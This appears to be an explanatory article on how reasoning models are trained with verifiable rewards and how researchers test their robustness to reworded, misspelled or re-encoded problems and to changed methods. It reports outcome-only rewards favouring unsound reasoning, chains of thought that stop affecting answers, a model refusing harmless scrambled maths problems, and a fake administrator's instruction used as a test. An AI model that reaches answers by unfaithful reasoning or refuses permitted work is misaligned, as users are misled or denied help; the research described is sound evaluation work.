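# Robustness of reasoning models to small prompt edits, and how far gains from reinforcement learning generalise

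## Reasoning models, how they are trained, and what is being tested

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Such models were new in 2024, and people still disagree about how to interpret the chains. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the two sides. Researchers at Apple reported that the models' accuracy collapsed completely on tasks that look easy. Models of the same type later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

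People who rely on a reasoning model may want to know whether it still solves a problem after a small change in wording, and whether its improvement from training carries over to problems unlike those it was trained on. The answer to either question could be no, and knowing what the training rewards helps explain why.

### From pretraining to a checked answer

Training begins with pretraining, where a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate answers or worked solutions it is given. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

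Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers with an automatic check, called a verifier. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, introduced the name. Earlier systems scored each answer with a second neural network trained on human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a simple function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For grade-school word problems, the function extracted the last number in the answer and compared it with the key. For programming problems, a verifier can run the model's code against test cases.

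Verifiers make mistakes. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that one maths checker available at the time dropped exponents when reading answers, turning a² into a, and that another could misjudge answers in an unusual format. Such errors distort both training and test scores, since tests use the same kind of program.

The order of the stages varies between developers. Tülu 3 went through SFT, then a stage of learning from preferred and rejected answers, then RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), skipped SFT for its first model, R1-Zero, and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained network. R1-Zero reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with thousands of conversational examples and then alternated reinforcement learning with SFT. These differences affect how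 to read a reported gain, because the gain is measured from the starting model, meaning the model as it stood before the reinforcement learning under study. Papers often call this the base model, whether it has had no fine-tuning or two rounds of it.

### One training step

Many RLVR systems use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). RLVR refers to where the reward comes from, while GRPO is a method for using rewards to update the model. Either can be used without the other. Tülu 3 used RLVR with an older algorithm, PPO, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used it with a learned reward model. DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with a verifier.

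A step of GRPO starts with a question, for which the model samples a group of answers. The verifier marks each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. Training then makes the tokens of the two correct answers more probable in that context and the tokens of the six wrong ones less probable. A limit on the size of each adjustment and a penalty for drifting too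 far from a reference copy of the model keep training stable.

The numbers depend on how many of the eight answers were right:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

A question that the model always or never solves gives no signal from the verifier, because all the answers get the same score. In practice, a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the answers agree, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *OR Else* (2026) lists how the standard deviation is computed as one of the things that affect the estimate. In the worked example, dividing by seven instead of eight inside the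 variance would give +1.62 and −0.54.

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Over the run, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

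### What the reward leaves out

Both correct answers in the worked example earned +1.73, regardless of the steps that led to them. In the outcome-based version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* describes, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so a false step in a correct answer is rewarded as much as a sound one. DeepSeek deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained, hoping the model would find strategies that human examples would have ruled out. The company's researchers later noted in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and they responded by training a second model to grade whole proofs.

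Examples of unsound reasoning that reaches a right answer are easy to find. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six types, using the output of a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Examples include reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and finding x = −5 where x is 5 in a problem that asks only for the absolute value. The model might also check a rule for three cases and declare it true for all, or assume that a triangle is equilateral when the best case happens to be equilateral. In a "miracle step", the type named in the title, the correct result appears after a derivation that does not lead to it.

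To find out where those sudden results came from, the team made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other unsound solutions. Mang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model remembered answers from pretraining. That is plausible, but 64 guesses is a lot, and the experiment doesn't trace any answer to its source. Stronger models from 2025 showed the same fault on 32 questions chosen to provoke it, at a rate of 4 in 29 for GPT-5 and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. Because of that selection, the rates don't show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

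A model's written steps sometimes have little effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought short at successive points and measured how likely the final answer already was. If it was just as likely near the beginning, the rest of the chain had little effect on it. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle-like tasks, and in 19 of them the answer came to depend less on the chain as training went on. The dependence grew reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. A little SFT on good worked solutions beforehand largely fixed the problem. The models were small, and several of the tasks turned out to need no written reasoning, so the result shows that rewarding only the answer allows this behaviour, but not how often it occurs in the strongest models.

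Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can favour sound reasoning even when the verifier checks only the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that this holds on average if sound chains of reasoning reach the right answer more often than unsound ones and the groups of sampled responses are large. Suppose 20% of chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%. By their formula, the average advantage is then about +1.46 for a sound chain and −0.36 for an unsound one. The effect is proportional to the difference between the two success rates, so it disappears if a remembered answer or a shortcut lets unsound chains succeed as often as sound ones. Whether RLVR teaches reasoning therefore depends a good deal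 on the training problems and on what the model had already seen of them.

### Counting attempts

Because a model samples its answers, it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Papers report three quantities. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct.

A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each problem on every attempt has the same expected pass@1, 50%, as a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. With four attempts per problem, the first model is expected to solve 94% of problems at least once (pass@4) and 6% all four times (pass^4), while the second scores 50% on both measures. A user who can check answers and discard the wrong ones would prefer the first model, while a user who must trust every answer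 would prefer the second. Researchers estimate pass@k from more than k samples per problem, and they disagree over whether reinforcement learning raises it when k is large.

### Memorisation and generalisation

Critics often say that a model has "memorised" a test, which can mean several things. In one textbook problem, one pipe fills a tank in 3 hours, a second fills it in 6, and the solver must find how long they take together. The pipes fill 1/3 and 1/6 of the tank per hour, or 1/2 together, so the answer is 2 hours.

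A model may have been trained on this problem and recall the answer, 2. It then fails if the times change to 4 and 12 hours, because the answer is now 3. Or it may recall the solution template, which is to add the rates and invert the sum, and this works for any filling times. But if the second pipe in the original problem *empties* the tank in 6 hours, the rates must be subtracted, and the tank takes 6 hours to fill. A model that still adds them and answers 2 is applying a familiar method where it does not fit, which is the third thing people mean by memorisation. Changing only the numbers can expose a recalled answer, but it does not expose this error.

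Recalling a template is hard to classify, because a student who has learned a formula does much the same. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) use "memorisation" only for near-exact recall of text seen before, "comprehension" for success through learned associations, and "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. On their account, the same question can fall into different categories depending on what the model has seen. A model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may solve the next through learned associations, and the correct answer looks the same in both cases.

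Generalisation also comes in degrees. The narrowest is success on new items of the same kind, such as a pipe problem with different times. Broader generalisation covers harder or recombined items, such as a problem with five pipes of which two open late, or a pipe problem that also needs a percentage. The broadest extends to other subjects, such as chemistry or law. Papers describe a test as out of distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training problems in some respect, so the term means little unless one knows what differs. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, drew its reinforcement learning questions from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and counted all its other benchmarks as out-of-domain, including further mathematics tests, some of them in Chinese. Gains on those mathematics tests are useful, but they show much narrower generalisation than gains in law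 would.

### Two questions, and why one score answers neither

To measure robustness, researchers give one model two versions of a test. If the model scores 90% on the original problems and 70% after harmless rewording, it is not robust to that edit. To measure how far a gain from reinforcement learning generalises, they compare the trained model with its starting model on at least two tests, one close to the training problems and one further away.

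A model can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose that training on pipe problems raises a model's score on them from 40% to 90%, and that it scores 89% when they are reworded, but that its score on scheduling puzzles stays at 35%. The model is robust to rewording, but its gain did not generalise to the puzzles. Another model might improve from 40% to 70% on pipe problems and from 35% to 50% on scheduling puzzles, then fall to 50% on pipe problems that contain an irrelevant sentence. Its gain generalised, but its score depends on the wording. These figures are invented, though real gains can be quite narrow. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, whose training questions were part of the RLVR data, while its average over twelve benchmarks went from 64.4 to 64.8.

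A single score on a fixed public test offers no such comparison. The test uses one wording of each problem and usually covers one subject, and there may be no score for the starting model. The score also depends on how answers are extracted from the model's output. The Tülu team found that a more forgiving extraction method could raise a reported MATH score by up to 10 points with no change to the model.

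Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, also makes scores hard to interpret. Tülu 3's developers kept some benchmarks aside until the end and removed overlapping items from their own data, but conceded that they could not rule out that closed models had trained on the same tests. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The contest took place about a year before the report came out, so its problems could have been in the pretraining text. If they were, the model had already been trained on them when it scored 15.6%, which suggests that leaked answers alone did not produce the rise. But reinforcement learning might also have made partly memorised answers easier to retrieve, and the two scores cannot rule that out.

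## Rewording a problem without changing its answer

Testers create the second version of a robustness test with meaning-preserving edits, which change a prompt without changing the problem or its correct answer. If accuracy is lower on the edited version, the edits made the problems harder for the model, but not necessarily because its reasoning is weak. The model may have misread a number, reached its token limit or refused to answer.

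### Six kinds of edit

The table shows six common edits to the pipe problem from the last section, in which one pipe fills a tank in 3 hours, a second fills it in 6, and both together fill it in 2.

| Edit | Example | What a drop would point to | How to check the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Alone, one pipe needs 3 hours to fill the tank and the other needs 6." | Reliance on familiar phrasing | Compare the numbers automatically, then have someone solve both versions |
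| Typing errors | "One pipe flils a tnak in 3 hours." | Trouble reading damaged words | Keep errors out of numbers, units, symbols and words such as "not" |
| Renaming | The pipes become hoses and the tank a pool | Reliance on particular names | Replace each name everywhere and look for clashes with names already in use |
| Reordering | The question comes before the filling times | Reliance on the usual order of facts | Look for words that refer back, such as "it" or "the second" |
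| Irrelevant sentence | "The tank was painted 4 years ago." | Trouble ignoring what does not matter | Ask a reader whether the sentence could affect the answer |
| Reversible re-encoding | "enO epip sllif a knat ni 3 sruoh" | Trouble decoding, solving, or both | Run a program that restores the original text |

Testers often use another language model to paraphrase problems, which can make the problems easier. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite questions from public tests and found that the rewrites occasionally raised the scores of open models. They suggest that the rewriting standardised the language, or that models handle model-written text more easily.

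Renaming the pipes in a problem is harmless, but a mathematician expects n to be a whole number and x to be any real number, so swapping those letters can change how a reader takes the problem. Reordering the facts can leave "the second pipe" with nothing to refer to. When the facts are independent of one another, a drop in accuracy after reordering is stronger evidence of a weakness in the model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which shuffling independent premises lowered accuracy on deduction problems by more than 30%.

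In a problem about pipes and a tank, an added sentence about paint is clearly irrelevant, but one about a small crack in the tank might not be, and a model that allows for a leak has not reasoned badly. A typing error that changes a digit creates a different problem. Re-encoding the text avoids both difficulties, since a program can prove that the original is recoverable, but it adds a second task because the model has to decode the problem before solving it.

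### Checking the edits

Romanou and colleagues consider an edit meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing needed to reach it. They had a language model judge 100 edited items for each combination of test and edit type. For the riskiest edits (typing errors, deleted function words, merged words and split words), three experts also labelled 35 items per combination. Of the judged items, 99.8% kept all the crucial information. If that rate holds for the unjudged items, those that lost crucial information can account for only about 0.2 points of any drop in score.

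Golsefid used a language model to produce 5,673 edited versions of 100 grade-school problems, and automatic checks rejected 1,200 of them before use. One check compared the numbers in each edited problem with those in the original. For most types of edit, a language model also had to confirm that the new text still implied the old. However, a checking model will tend to reject text that it can't follow, and the models under test might have struggled with the same text. The surviving edits may therefore be milder than the mistakes people make when they type.

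### Thirteen reversible transformations

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took re-encoding furthest, with 13 transformations of the problems in AIME 2024 and 2025.

Three of the transformations replace or add words. "Not Not" puts "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. "Opposites" replaces words with others and defines the replacements in the prompt, so that "most" means "least". "Wrappers" turns p into 3(p) and explains that 3(p) means p. Another three interleave the problem with a second one, by line, by word or by character, and ask for a solution to only the first. Three more reverse the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters within each word. The other four write the text into a grid, following a zigzag (the rail fence cipher), going around the edge of a rectangle, or running back and forth along the rows or the columns.

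The team confirmed with Python scripts that the original text could be recovered from every transformation. They also cleaned up the problem texts, for instance by replacing line breaks with semicolons, and did the same to the unedited baseline so that the clean-up would not affect the comparison. For every transformation except "Not Not", they used a prompt that gave the decoding rule in plain English and instructed the model to recover the original problem before solving it. They sampled 8 answers per problem from each of three commercial models and 16 from each of five open ones, and counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong. They ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning effort set very high.

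| Model | Average drop in accuracy over the 13 transformations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52%, mostly through refusals |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The averages hide large differences between transformations. All eight models scored fairly well on problems with substituted words, but the open models did badly on reversals and grids. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on the rail fence and on problems interleaved by character. Scores also depended on the direction of the text. On AIME 2024, Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked through the rows and 65% when it snaked through the columns, while Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1% respectively.

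Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to the standard way of presenting a problem. If that were the whole explanation, a model would recover the original problem and then fail to solve it. The published scores can't show whether this happened.

### What the drops measure

The transformations are small only in that they lose no information. The team calls them trivial for a person with pen, paper and the decoding rule, but gives no timings or error rates from people, and decoding a few hundred characters from a zigzag by hand would be slow. Scattering the letters over a grid also replaces familiar tokens with unfamiliar ones, which makes the text harder for the model in a way that doesn't affect a human reader. The word substitutions were the closest to ordinary rewording and did the least harm. Even among these, "Wrappers" is an odd case, because 3(p)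 normally means three times p in mathematics.

A low rate of decoding errors can produce a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a model copies each character of a 300-character problem correctly 99.8% of the time. It will recover the whole text correctly in about 55% of attempts (0.998 to the power 300). If any wrong character spoiled the problem, a model that normally solves 90% of the problems would now score 49%, even though its ability to solve them had not changed. This exaggerates the effect, because many wrong characters would do no harm in practice. Golikov and colleagues do not report how often the models recovered the text, so it is unknown how much of the 47% or the 53% comes from decoding. A tester could find out by having the model write out the decoded problem and calculating accuracy separately for the attempts where it matches the original.

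The token limit probably explains only some of the failures. On the rectangle task, Nemotron-7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and scored 0%. Given the limit of 32,000, at least about half of its answers must have run past 22,000, and many were probably cut off. A higher limit might not have helped, since the team describes these answers as unproductive loops. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column snake, where it scored about 1%. At most about 40% of those answers can have reached the limit, so most of its failures there had some other cause.

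Claude Opus 4.6 refused most of the prompts that involved rearranged characters. The team suspects that the model's safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to smuggle in forbidden instructions, but did not test this. A refusal counts as a failure for someone who needs the model to handle such prompts, but a study of reasoning would do better to report refusals separately, because they don't show whether the model could have solved the problems.

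Golikov and colleagues ran one experiment that required no decoding. They put several unedited problems in one prompt, had the model solve them in order, and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, were less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. In the open models they could inspect, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems while the model worked on the last one. They infer that a model's earlier reasoning interferes with its later reasoning. This could also partly explain the difficulty with ciphers, since decoding fills the context with text before the mathematics begins. But the attention figures don't show whether attention to earlier problems caused the errors, and the experiment lengthened the task without rewording any problem.

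The benchmark shows that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually decode and solve problems within 32,000 tokens, and that several open models could not. Milder edits are needed to test whether those open models depend on ordinary wording.

### Paraphrases, padding and irrelevant sentences

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. Their word-level edits include typing errors, deleted function words and extra spaces. Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt. Added context includes personas and emotional phrases. The table gives the loss in percentage points for four of the models.

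| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss under the most harmful edit of its group, averaged over the six benchmarks. This overstates the effect of a typical edit, since the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low even when none of the edits matters. Allowing for this, paraphrasing had almost no effect on most of the models, while damaged words lowered the scores of all of them. GPT-5 is the exception on paraphrases, but it ran with minimal thinking, so its result does not show how the model performs at full reasoning effort.

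A single edit also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, although models with nearly equal scores can easily change places. Edits can compound, too. On the MMLU benchmark, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by as much as 45%.

The study also computes a brittleness score, the share of the variance in a model's marks that comes from wording rather than from differences in difficulty between questions. Suppose a model sees two questions in ten versions each, and gets the first right every time and the second right five times. Its accuracy is 75%, and the variance of its marks (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The difference between the two questions accounts for 0.0625 of this, and differences between versions of the second question account for the other 0.125. The brittleness score is therefore 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or about 67%.

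By this measure, wording accounts for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. But Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so a question that the model gets right half the time by luck looks as sensitive to wording as one whose answer does depend on it. They therefore treat the score as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

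*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a competition on olympiad mathematics, reports much larger losses. It asks entrants to predict, from a model's internal workings, whether a model that answers a problem correctly will still do so after the problem is edited. In its examples, rephrasing a geometry problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another problem cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. On a third problem, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 60% to 20%, whether the edit changed names or added irrelevant but plausible information.

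The organisers picked these individual problems to show that their edits can mislead strong models, so the results are weak evidence about average losses. The proposal does not give the number of attempts, but every percentage is a multiple of ten, which would fit ten attempts per version. With ten attempts, a model equally good at both versions would produce a split as uneven as ten correct answers against six about 9% of the time, before allowing for how the examples were selected. For the competition itself, the organisers plan to leave out problems that a model does not reliably solve in their original form. That rule might exclude several of the published examples, where the model solved the original only 60% of the time.

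The organisers' mathematicians also write "expert" edits, which exploit conventions and unstated assumptions while keeping the answer the same. One of these lowered the score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 70% to 20%. Such edits are hard to classify, because a problem that relies on an unstated assumption may be less clear than the original, even if an expert would still reach the same answer.

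Irrelevant sentences were once among the most damaging edits. GSM-NoOp, from the 2024 paper that introduced GSM-Symbolic, added to each grade-school problem a single clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. Golsefid gives the largest loss as 65%, and reports results for four later or smaller models on the same 100 problems with irrelevant but plausible sentences added. The scores below weight each answer by how much the edit changed the text, so heavily edited problems count for more.

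| Model | Unedited | Paraphrase | Typing errors | Irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 | 68.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 | 72.9 |

The distractions badly affected only GPT-4o mini. Golsefid did not reuse GSM-NoOp's clauses, which were written to look relevant, so the two results are not directly comparable. The problems are also easy for o4-mini, and a distraction that has little effect on easy problems may still matter on an olympiad problem, as the Qwen3.5 example suggests. Still, a large drop in accuracy reported in 2024 is poor evidence about a reasoning model released later.

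The same study added conflicting instructions, from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation up to a fake administrator's command. These lowered o4-mini's weighted score to 87.1 and Gemini's to 74.0. The correct answer to the original problem stays the same, but the prompt now contains incompatible instructions, so this is better seen as a test of which instruction the model follows than of rewording.

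### Typing errors and the value of thinking

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that reasoning models notice a misspelling, work out the intended word and carry on. The study misspelled 10% of the words, either by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard errors and to 56.9% with swaps. When fillers such as "um" were added instead, accuracy was 84.0%.

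The team attributes the drop in accuracy to tokens. A misspelled word breaks into unusual fragments, which the model misreads and gives too much attention to. The evidence for this is mixed. In a control experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, keyboard errors lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 64.2%, compared with 66.2% for harmless padding of the same length. But swapped letters broke up the words just as much and left accuracy at 68.2%. In the main experiment, swaps did more harm than keyboard errors. The same model, at the same rate of errors, scored 42.0% with swaps and 51.8% with keyboard errors. Zhu and colleagues also found that errors like those in scanned text fragmented words more than swaps did, yet barely affected a 70-billion-parameter model. They conclude that fragments do harm mainly when the model has rarely seen them.

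Part of the loss on GSM8K has a simpler cause, which is that some swaps change the numbers in the problem. Among problems that four open models had solved in their original form, a swap made the answer wrong 77% of the time when it touched a number and 33% of the time when it didn't. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84 and creates a different problem. A model that solves the problem as printed is then marked wrong, while one that remembers the original answer is marked right. Many of these edits therefore do not preserve meaning, although swaps outside the numbers cause errors too. This may help explain why o4-mini lost nothing to typing errors in Golsefid's test, which required the numbers to stay intact, but the models and the kinds of noise also differed.

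This caution also applies to the result that has drawn the argument about reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with thinking off and with it set to high, on 100 questions from each of four tests. Of these, BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA covers everyday physical knowledge, and HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

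| Test | Off: clean | Off: keyboard | Off: swaps | High: clean | High: keyboard | High: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 88 | 77 | 87 | 89 | 70 | 86 |
| PIQA | 95 | 79 | 88 | 91 | 83 | 90 |
| HellaSwag | 83 | 77 | 86 | 86 | 63 | 78 |
| GSM8K | 97 | 93 | 82 | 96 | 87 | 73 |
| Average | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

With keyboard errors, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 14.7 points when thinking and 9.3 when not. The team suggests that a longer chain of thought carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it. However, most of the gap comes from HellaSwag. Without that test, the average losses are 12.0 and 10.3 points, and on PIQA the model lost less when thinking under both kinds of error. Each question is worth a full point in a test score, so a few answers could change these comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that thinking did not protect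 GPT-5.4 from typing errors, and weaker evidence that it increased the losses.

The size of the loss can also mislead when the clean scores differ, because a model may lose more points under one prompt and still solve more of the altered problems. The same team gave GPT-4o the GSM8K problems with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Swapping letters in the problems lowered accuracy from 90% to 70% with the instruction, and from 42% to 40% without it.

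In Brittlebench, a chain of thought reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss to typing errors, deleted function words and extra spaces from 2.79 points to 2.38. GPT-5.4's result went in the opposite direction, but the 0.41-point improvement is so small that both results support the same main conclusion, that writing out more steps does little for a model that has trouble reading the text.

Correcting the text before the model answers does not reliably restore accuracy either. With Llama 3.1 8B, Zhu and colleagues found that a spell-checker recovered 13% of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on GSM8K but increased the loss from swaps. Asking the model to correct the prompt recovered half of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors on GSM8K. On BoolQ, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on.

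*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, want or intend. The study compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on established psychological tests of this ability and on new prompts designed to test robustness. Models from the two groups can differ in size, age and training data, so an advantage for the reasoning models may not come from reasoning. The GPT-5.4 experiment avoids this problem by using the same model twice. The findings are still compatible, because working through a story step by step could help a model with an unfamiliar version of the story but not with a misspelled word.

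### Before and after reinforcement learning

GPT-5.4 uses the same underlying network with thinking on or off, so the typing-error experiment shows the effect of writing a chain of thought, not the effect of the reinforcement learning that taught the model to write one. Measuring the effect of that training would require testing the model on the edited problems both before and after reinforcement learning. Golikov and colleagues blame the open models' failures partly on current reinforcement learning methods, but none of their comparisons includes a model from before that training.

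The closest work concerns models that answer questions about images. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined five models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct. Training had mixed results on ordinary questions about counting and spatial relations. On one such test, CV-Bench, the starting model scored 78.6% and the trained models scored between 72.7% and 82.3%. On questions that needed several steps of spatial reasoning, the starting model scored 61.2% and all five trained models scored lower.

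The team then added a caption that suggested a wrong answer, or began the model's chain of thought with a false statement. Both substantially lowered the open models' accuracy. Adding a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong" to the misleading caption improved accuracy. A caption that suggested the right answer raised accuracy, but adding the disclaimer to it lowered accuracy. The models evidently relied on the text beside the image. Commercial models made the same kinds of mistake but were affected much less.

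These edits are harsher than a paraphrase because they add a false statement to the prompt. The image still determines the answer, but the model has to resolve the conflict between the image and the text. A drop in performance may therefore be due more to the model relying too much on the user than to sensitivity to wording.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their own reinforcement learning and tracked the models during training. Accuracy on the ordinary tests rose, but the final answer agreed less often with the preceding chain of thought, and the models could become less robust to changes in the surrounding text. Higher scores after training can therefore come with greater sensitivity to edits, at least for models of this type and size.

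The models coped better with misleading captions after training that included questions with both correct and incorrect ones. Mixing the two makes sense because a model that saw only false captions could learn to ignore captions altogether. Testers should also try the trained model on kinds of edit that it did not see in training, because otherwise the result may show only that it has learned to handle one kind.

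Adding the edited examples did not stop the models' answers from becoming inconsistent with their chains of thought. Rewarding the model for consistency between the two restored it. But when the team combined this reward with the edited examples, training became unstable and the models were prone to learning shortcuts, with little gain in robustness.

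## Changing the numbers or the method a problem needs

A model that has memorised an answer can pass every test in the last section, because meaning-preserving edits do not change the answer. Two other kinds of edit do. A value-changing edit, such as new filling times for the two pipes, leaves a problem that the same method can solve, while a method-changing edit, such as making the second pipe empty the tank, makes a different method necessary.

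Testers change both the numbers and the required method, in separate edits to the same problem, because changing only the numbers can reveal that a model recalled an answer but not that it uses a method where it doesn't apply. If they made only the edit that changes the method, they could not tell whether any other edit would have caused the same failure.

### Writing the two versions

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, February 2025) modifies problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Twelve annotators, all PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds, wrote a simple variant of each problem, which changes the values, and a hard variant, which changes the method needed. They changed as little of the wording as they could and made sure that both new answers differed from the original. A second annotator independently checked each answer, and the team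 then reviewed every problem on which the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the key. After the team discarded the variants that failed these checks, 279 problems remained.

The last check is slightly one-sided because it catches mistakes in the answer key where o1-mini gave a different answer, but misses any mistake that o1-mini and the annotators both made.

Most of the simple variants only change numbers. The hard ones might raise the degree of a polynomial, make a number too large to check every case, or remove a symmetry that the short solution relied on. Working out in advance what the old method would give also helps to identify why a model fails. If a problem about two pipes filling a tank is changed so that the first fills it in 4 hours and the second empties it in 12, the correct answer is 6 hours, but the old method of adding the rates gives 3. A model that answers 3 has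 very likely used the old method, whereas an answer of 5 could have many causes.

### Results on the 279 problems

The team tested 18 models and did not let them run code, since a short program can solve many of the problems by brute force. The strongest models date from late 2024. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
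| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The published drop of 16.5 points for o1-mini is the difference between its scores on the simple variants and the hard ones. Its score drops 15.8 points from the original problems to the hard variants.

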